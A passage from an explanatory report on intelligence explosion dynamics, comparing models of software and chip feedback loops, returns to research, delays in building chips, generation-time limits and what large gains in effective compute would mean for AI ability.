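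Retraining can even help slightly in the later stages. Once progress slows, companies can train models for longer again, so the pace falls more gradually. This may be why slightly more runs reach 10 years in the variant.

### If automation is gradual

In the main model, full automation happens suddenly. In the gradual variant, AI at first makes software progress 10% faster, and this speed-up grows over five years to the same final range of 2 to 32 times.

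In the variant with a gradual start, the share of runs that reach 10 years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%. This is probably because the variant drops the main model's allowance for earlier progress, which raises the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance from 11 years to 14. With the same inputs, a gradual start would make the explosion smaller, since weaker AI would have used up some of the gains beforehand.

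### Why 30 years in one is so unlikely

Davidson and Houlden think progress could easily average more than 3 times the recent pace over a year, and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works. At one order of magnitude (OOM) per year of progress, fitting 30 years of progress into one would take 30 OOMs of software gains. Their range ends at 16 OOMs, and would have ended at only 20 if they had not lowered the upper limit.

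They make an exception for a new kind of AI that improves enormously without much more effective compute, which they consider more likely than 30 OOMs of efficiency gains. The model can't represent this case because it assumes that each doubling of effective compute keeps raising ability as much as it has in recent years. It also can't represent the opposite case, in which current methods stop working soon after full automation.

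### If returns don't fall in a straight line

The model's steady decline in r is a convenient assumption. Returns to research are lower in most fields than they have been in software, which is a reason to expect r to fall as software matures. But nobody has measured the shape of the decline, and Davidson and Houlden say their assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might collapse while software is still far from the limit, perhaps because the remaining gains require enormous experiments. They might also stay high until software is within about an order of magnitude of the limit.

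The table compares three possible paths, using the median inputs and a limit 11 years away:

| Path of r, starting from 1.2 | Progress in the first year (years) |
|---|---|
| Falls steadily to zero after only 3 OOMs | 2.4 |
| Falls steadily to zero at 11 OOMs | 4.4 |
| Stays at 1.2 until the limit | 11, reached after 10.5 months |

In the last row, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before, all the way to the limit. Over 88 doublings, this reduction compounds and shortens the doubling time from 11 days to about 13 hours. The straight-line decline prevents this by bringing r below 1 after only 15 doublings.

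At the median r, the shape of the decline matters more than the position of the limit. Moving the limit from 6 to 16 years raises first-year progress from 3.4 to 5.2 years, while changing the shape raises it from 2.4 to 11 years. The Monte Carlo simulation varies the position but always uses the same shape, so its percentages leave out one of the largest uncertainties.

An early fall in returns seems the more likely of the two alternatives when the stock of chips is fixed, because some algorithms depend on scale and experiments are scarce. If returns fell to zero after 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), it wouldn't matter whether the theoretical limit was 11 OOMs or 16.

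### Separating efficiency from capability

Davidson and Houlden convert greater ability into an equivalent number of extra copies. In an October 2026 paper for GovAI, Tadepalli objects to growth models that treat researchers as interchangeable in this way. Such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

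Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and tracks both capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computation. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for the tasks that still need people, while capability gains alone spread a fixed supply of computation over more and more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to both are above 1.

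The returns to efficiency are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli estimates that AI does about 2.5 times as much work per unit of computation each year on a fixed set of tasks, while staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. On the logarithmic scale the paper uses, this gives:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Tadepalli measures capability by the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The evaluator METR found that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Tadepalli calculates returns to capability of 3.45 after removing the part of this growth due to chips and allowing for how well one task can substitute for another.

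| Returns to | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations in which both conditions hold, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. Acceleration continues in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

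Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 is close to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, but the two numbers measure different things. Davidson and Houlden include gains in capability, which doubled their estimate at an early step. In Tadepalli's model, more capability can't make up for slow gains in efficiency, so the high returns to capability don't raise the estimate.

Tadepalli's model has no software limit, so AI progress becomes infinite in a finite time whenever both returns are above 1. The model can show whether progress would keep accelerating, but not how large the explosion would be. It also omits computation for experiments and always leaves some research tasks to people, whereas Davidson and Houlden's model starts after AI has taken over all of them.

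Using Tadepalli's 1.07 as the starting r in Davidson and Houlden's model gives a rough estimate of the explosion's size. With the other inputs at their medians, the pace of progress peaks after 0.7 years' worth of gains, and the first year brings 3.5 years of progress. The first year would bring 3.0 years of progress at an r of 1, and 1.5 at an r of 0.6. The line between an explosion and no explosion is sharp in Tadepalli's model, but in a model with a limit and a large initial speed-up, first-year progress is similar just above and just below that line.

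## What happens when software gains run out and better chips are needed

With the median inputs, software progress slows to its old pace after about 29 months, well before software reaches its limit. Any further rapid progress would have to come mainly from better chips, and later from more of them. Chips could add several orders of magnitude of effective compute, but they take much longer to reach data centres than new software.

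### Adding up the limits

The simplest estimate of the total growth in effective compute is the sum of the separate limits. In their February 2025 note, Davidson and colleagues add 13 orders of magnitude (OOMs) for software, 6 for chip technology, 5 for chip production with energy collected on Earth, and 9 more with energy collected in space. For the 5 OOMs, they assume that AI chips' share of the world's electricity rises 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth raises the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000. Capturing all the sun's output would add another factor of a billion, or 9 OOMs.

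| Sources of growth | February 2025 note | March 2025 essay | Lower estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Software and chip technology | 19 | 18 | 14 |
| The same, plus chip production on Earth's energy | 24 | 23 | 19 |
| The same, with all the sun's output | 33 | 32 | 28 |

The last column uses the largest training runs of 2026 as the baseline for software gains. It also limits chip gains to 4 OOMs, the central estimate for chips that erase information in the usual way.

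Adding software and hardware OOMs is correct when a software gain is worth the same factor on new chips as on old ones. Training data that halves the computation a model needs would halve it on any chip. But a method that relies on the strengths of a particular chip may lose value on a different one. Suppose 2 of software's 13 OOMs came from methods fitted to today's chips, and devices beyond CMOS ran those methods badly. A company that switched would have 17 OOMs, not 19, until researchers adapted the methods. Forethought lists algorithms designed together with new hardware among the slowest kinds of software progress.

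Some gains could also be counted in both estimates. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of about nine in the efficiency of Nvidia's newest chips. A company benefits only once researchers know how to train models with 4-bit numbers, so an estimate of software progress might include the same factor. Counting it twice would overstate the total gain by almost one OOM.

Better chips can also increase the gains from software, making the total gain larger than the sum of hardware and software gains estimated separately. This is because better chips allow larger training runs, which make scale-dependent algorithms more valuable. In projections by Gundlach and colleagues, software gained roughly twice as many orders of magnitude when training runs grew. Estimates of software progress on a fixed stock of chips may therefore leave out gains that better chips would make possible.

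A single total also hides the uncertainty. Software might have 6 to 16 OOMs of room to improve, and chips 2 to 6.5. If the two are independent and every value in each range is equally likely, their sum has a 90% chance of falling between about 10 and 20 OOMs, with a midpoint of 15. It has only about a 14% chance of reaching 19, although reversible computing could raise the upper end of the chip range.

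### Waiting for new chips

Better chip technology doesn't help AI until factories have made the new chips and companies have installed them. How long this takes depends on the kind of improvement. Nvidia can often send a new design straight to an existing factory. When ASML improves its machines, it has to build the new ones and factories have to install them before they can start printing chips. Advances in basic materials science can take even longer to reach finished chips.

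A company in a hurry would start with the quickest improvements, such as fine-tuning. Forethought expects that as these run out, the company would move to slower ones, beginning with chip designs that existing factories can make, and look for ways to shorten the delays.

Each gain also arrives gradually, because new chips take time to install. Suppose a company replaces a twelfth of its chips each month, measured by power use, with chips that are ten times as efficient. After one month, its total computing has grown by only 75%, and the full tenfold gain takes a year.

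Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI designed, illustrates the delays. OpenAI and its partner Broadcom took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Tom's Hardware calls this extremely fast for a chip of its kind. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out and say design work began in mid-2024, which would put tape-out in late 2025. *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have a limited number of systems in place in 2026 and more capacity in 2027.

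So about a year passed between the finished design and the first systems. Even if AI had done all nine months of design work in a day, the first systems would still have taken about another year. Jalapeño only runs models that are already trained, so OpenAI still needs other companies' chips for training.

If AI starts designing chips on the day it takes over AI research, and design takes nine months and manufacturing and installation take another twelve, the first of those chips arrive after 21 months. In the median run, software has by then gained 5.6 years' worth of progress and is still improving faster than it did before the explosion, so better chips could become the main source of progress before software slows to its old pace.

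If returns to software research start at 2.4 instead of 1.2, software achieves 10.3 of its 11 possible orders of magnitude of improvement in the first year. The company then waits about nine months for the first new chips. Progress therefore stops more abruptly after a faster software explosion, unless AI also shortens the wait for chips.

### Returns to chip research

Once new chips arrive, AI can use them for more research, including on chips. Whether this makes progress accelerate depends on the returns to research, as it does for software. According to Forethought, historical data suggest that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has yielded about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar. The corresponding estimate for software is 1.2.

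The figure of 5 is too high for this purpose. It covers all inputs, including laboratories and equipment, whereas AI would supply only the thinking. It also measures price, and price cuts alone can add only about one order of magnitude. Returns should fall, too, as chips approach their limits. Forethought still thinks that doubling the thinking alone would probably more than double output.

A rough estimate of how long this would last assumes, as in the software model, that returns fall linearly to zero at the limit. If returns started at 5, progress would accelerate until chips had covered 80% of the distance to the limit, or 3.2 of 4 OOMs. If they started at 2.5, it would accelerate for 60% of the distance, or 2.4 OOMs. Software with a starting value of 1.2 stops accelerating after only a sixth of the distance to its own limit.

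The chip loop therefore looks stronger than the software loop, but it starts out much slower. To match the recent pace of software progress, AI would have to make chip efficiency grow about seven to ten times as fast as it has recently.

Forethought gives these rough odds that progress would accelerate after full automation, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles:

| What AI has automated | Chance that progress accelerates |
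|---|---|
| Software research | 50% |
| Chip research only | 65% |
| Software and chip research | 75% |
| Chip production only | 80% |
| All three | 90% |

Software and chip feedback loops can together accelerate growth even if each is too weak to do so alone, because their returns add. Suppose doubling research effort produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip efficiency. Together these make 1.2 doublings of effective compute, so the supply of AI research labour more than doubles and the next round goes faster.

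If the software and chip loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one was strong enough alone would be 82.5%, already higher than the 75% estimate for software and chips together. The lower estimate makes sense if the same problems, such as ideas getting harder to find, would weaken both loops.

### AI's part in chip design in 2026

AI already helps design chips, though it is far from doing all the work. OpenAI says its models helped the Jalapeño team explore possible implementations and shorten the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying. The company also credits close collaboration between its engineers and Broadcom's, so the nine months are not a measure of how much time AI saved.

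Chip companies are adopting similar tools. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, planned to make a platform of seven specialised AI agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). *Rambus, ChipAgents to accelerate chip design with agentic AI* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that the chip company Rambus is adopting agents from the startup ChipAgents throughout its design and verification work.

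The most ambitious example is Frostbite, a processor architecture that a startup says its AI agents designed from scratch. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that it delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that carries out instructions in sequence. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the figure was 3.83 times. These would be gains of about 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs, but they come from tests before anyone had made the chip. Frostbite is also a general-purpose processor, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI could improve Nvidia's AI chips.

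The result was much less impressive on a harder chip-design benchmark that Nvidia and ChipAgents released in October 2026. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

All these examples concern design. The chip technology loop also requires AI to do the kind of manufacturing research done at companies such as TSMC and ASML. Better designs can achieve some of the 2 OOMs that remain within CMOS, but going further requires new devices and new ways of making them.

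### Gradual, bumpy and rapid explosions

Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible. They differ in how far software gets on its own and how long chips take to follow:

| Scenario | Software | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Can't drive accelerating progress, even together with chip research | AI and robots also take over chip production. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up over time |
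| Bumpy | Improves rapidly, then slows after about 3 OOMs | Progress resumes later and somewhat slowly, then becomes extremely fast |
| Rapid | Gains 6 OOMs or more within months | Better technology shortens the delays, so chips take over before software noticeably slows |

The gradual scenario follows from weak returns to effort. If doubling effort brings 0.4 doublings of software and 0.5 of chip technology, the total of 0.9 is too low for progress to accelerate. Chip production could add about 1 more, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Progress would then accelerate, but each round would include the years it takes to build a factory. The scenario still ends with effective compute doubling every few months or faster, because production has much room to grow.

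In the bumpy scenario, software returns fall early. In the software model, when returns reach zero after 3 OOMs, the first year brings 2.4 years of progress and the second brings little more. With a 21-month wait for AI-designed chips, the slow period would last most of a year, and the new chips would at first make up only a small share of the chip stock. Some progress would continue, since companies would keep buying the chips that factories already make. At the recent rate, those purchases would add about 0.7 OOMs of training compute a year.

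The rapid scenario requires both a distant software limit and shorter delays in printing and installing chips. Greenblatt's median guess of 6 OOMs of software progress in the first year would satisfy the first requirement. Davidson and Houlden's median inputs fall a little short, with 4.4 OOMs in the first year and 5.8 by the end of the second. But even with 10 OOMs of software progress, there would be a pause if printing and installing chips still took a year.

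Forethought gives two reasons to expect shorter delays. AI would automate the quickest work first and could use the resulting progress to speed up the rest. The slowest kinds of research, such as materials science, also seem to contribute less to chip progress than design does. This argument is good for the 2 OOMs of gains within CMOS but weaker for gains beyond CMOS, which depend on new devices and therefore on the slowest research.

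### The shortest trip round the loop

How fast an explosion can get depends on how far these delays can shrink. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who take two years to double the speed of computers. They think twice as fast on the faster machines, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, they would complete infinitely many doublings in four years.

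Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the example to show what runaway growth requires. Ord calls the time for one trip round a feedback loop the generation time. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … = a finite number

In Solomonoff's example, infinitely many rounds of improvement take a total of 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, the total is infinite, however much each round improves the AI. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each round improves the AI by a larger factor than the last, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

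A minimum also makes a large difference to finite amounts of progress. The table applies different minimums to Solomonoff's example and shows how long 13 doublings would take, which is about 4 OOMs:

| Shortest possible generation | Time for 13 doublings |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 4 years |
| 3 months | 6 years |
| 6 months | 8.5 years |
| 1 year | 14 years |

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's method of printing chips takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the tools and instructions around the model) in seconds, but this would probably soon stop helping if the model stayed the same.

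Forethought is more open to very short delays. It finds it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double about once a day, 100 times as fast as in recent years. Fruit fly populations can double within days, and each new fly has a brain, so some kinds of computing hardware can replicate that quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and chips that can might take longer to make.

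If there is a minimum generation time, and each generation improves AI by about the same factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress starts exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach the minimum, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

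Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, and most of them could stop an explosion well before the totals of 19 or 24 OOMs:

- Weaknesses in the AI that starts the explosion could make progress stall early.
- Training data may lack the information that some skills require, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible software.
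- The best possible silicon chip may be far below the limits of physics. For CMOS, the ceiling is about 2 OOMs away.
- Resources are finite. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so using all of them would add 11 OOMs to the 33 for the sun, but expanding beyond the solar system would be slow.
- Intelligence has limits of its own. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system.

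The estimate of 13 OOMs for software gains assumes that AI gets past the first three OOMs. It is an estimate of how efficiently any software could learn, whether or not today's methods lead to that efficiency.

### When data centres can't keep up

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that delays limit the speed of an explosion. In Burtsev's model, R is the strength of the feedback from better AI to research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, small improvements grow as they pass through the loop. However much research effort a company adds, they can't grow faster than this rate:

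maximum growth rate = ln R / τ

τ is the delay before an improvement helps with further research. If R is 3 and the delay is half a year, as in Burtsev's main scenarios, an extra gain can double about every 4 months. With the 21-month delay for new chips, it can double only about every 13 months.

Burtsev also models what happens when software improves faster than companies can build data centres. He places human-level AI and superintelligence on a scale of ability, and assumes that superintelligence takes 100 times as much computing to run as human-level AI. Available computing grows by about 28% a year. Burtsev defines physical headroom as the computing available when software reaches human level, divided by the computing that human-level AI needs.

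Burtsev tries ratios of 8, 2 and 0.75 in a scenario where software alone would take about 12 years to get from human level to superintelligence. The model's equations give roughly these delays:

| Available computing ÷ required computing | Delay to human-level AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none |
| 2 | none | 4 years |
| 0.75 | 1 year | 8 years |

The inputs are illustrative, and growth of 28% a year is very slow by recent standards. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate superintelligence would arrive on time in all three rows. A hardware shortage matters most when software improves quickly. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software takes less than half a year to get from human level to superintelligence, but data centres would need about 2.6 years to catch up, even with a ratio of 8 and 2.6-fold annual growth.

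Power, cooling and construction, rather than thermodynamics, could hold back an intelligence explosion while chips still had at least 4 orders of magnitude of room to improve. Better chips would then be especially valuable because they allow more computing on the same power supply.

In Burtsev's scenarios, however, extra computing only lets a company run AI that its software already makes possible. In Forethought's scenarios, better chips also speed up research, so a chip shortage would slow software progress too. Burtsev accepts that computing can strengthen the feedback but leaves this effect out of the delays to keep the scenarios simple.

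The model supports something like the bumpy scenario. Within one approach to AI, research eventually gets so hard that R falls below 1 and the acceleration ends. A breakthrough can raise the ceiling and restart the acceleration, so an explosion could come in several bursts with slower periods between them.

### What the totals would mean for ability

Forethought counts every 3 OOMs of effective compute as one jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, the March essay's 18 OOMs for software and chips would be six jumps, and 14 OOMs would be between four and five. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates 5 to 6 OOMs for the two jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and including improvements made after pretraining raises this to about 7. One jump could therefore take 2.5 to 3.5 OOMs, so 18 OOMs would be five to seven jumps.

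In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the physical computation in the largest training runs to grow about 10,000-fold before power and other limits stopped it. Combined with better algorithms, this nearer-term growth would bring at least one more leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A software feedback loop could add a million-fold gain, roughly another leap of the same size.

Davidson and Houlden's example of 30 million AI researchers draws on Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research. In that post, a million-fold gain turns 20,000 copies of an AI, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher, into 20 million copies that work four times as fast. Each is about 6 standard deviations better than the best people in its field. That gap would be larger than the one between the best person in a profession of 2 million and the median member, which is about 5 standard deviations.

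The skill estimate assumes that each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute improves skill by about 1.2 standard deviations. On exams with known human scores, GPT-4 did about 1 standard deviation better than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. In programming and mathematics contests, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about 1 standard deviation better than the model before it, and each step probably took about ten times as much computation. Other comparisons suggest larger gains. The correlation between brain size and IQ implies 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM, and AlphaGo Zero's performance at Go implies 2 to 4.

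Greenblatt gives these figures huge error bars and warns that extra skill could stop being useful in some fields soon after AI passes the best humans. Extending the figures to the full totals is even more doubtful, because the evidence for skill comes from steps of about one OOM, mostly within the range of human ability. At the same rates, 19 OOMs would mean a billion times as many copies, each working about 70 times as fast and 23 standard deviations more skilled.

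Ord warns that even unlimited effective compute might not produce an AI that is better than people at everything. Some measures can rise without limit while ability hardly changes. For example, an AI that makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 hours of work already completes 99.9% of one-hour tasks without a mistake. A million-fold increase in the time between mistakes would be 6 OOMs of progress on that measure, but it could raise the success rate on those tasks by only 0.1 percentage points.

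Effective compute could be misleading in a similar way, because much of AI's recent progress depends on answers that a computer can check. Where work can't be graded reliably, performance may level off however much computation a company uses. Better chips would let the company train for longer, but they wouldn't provide a way to grade the work.
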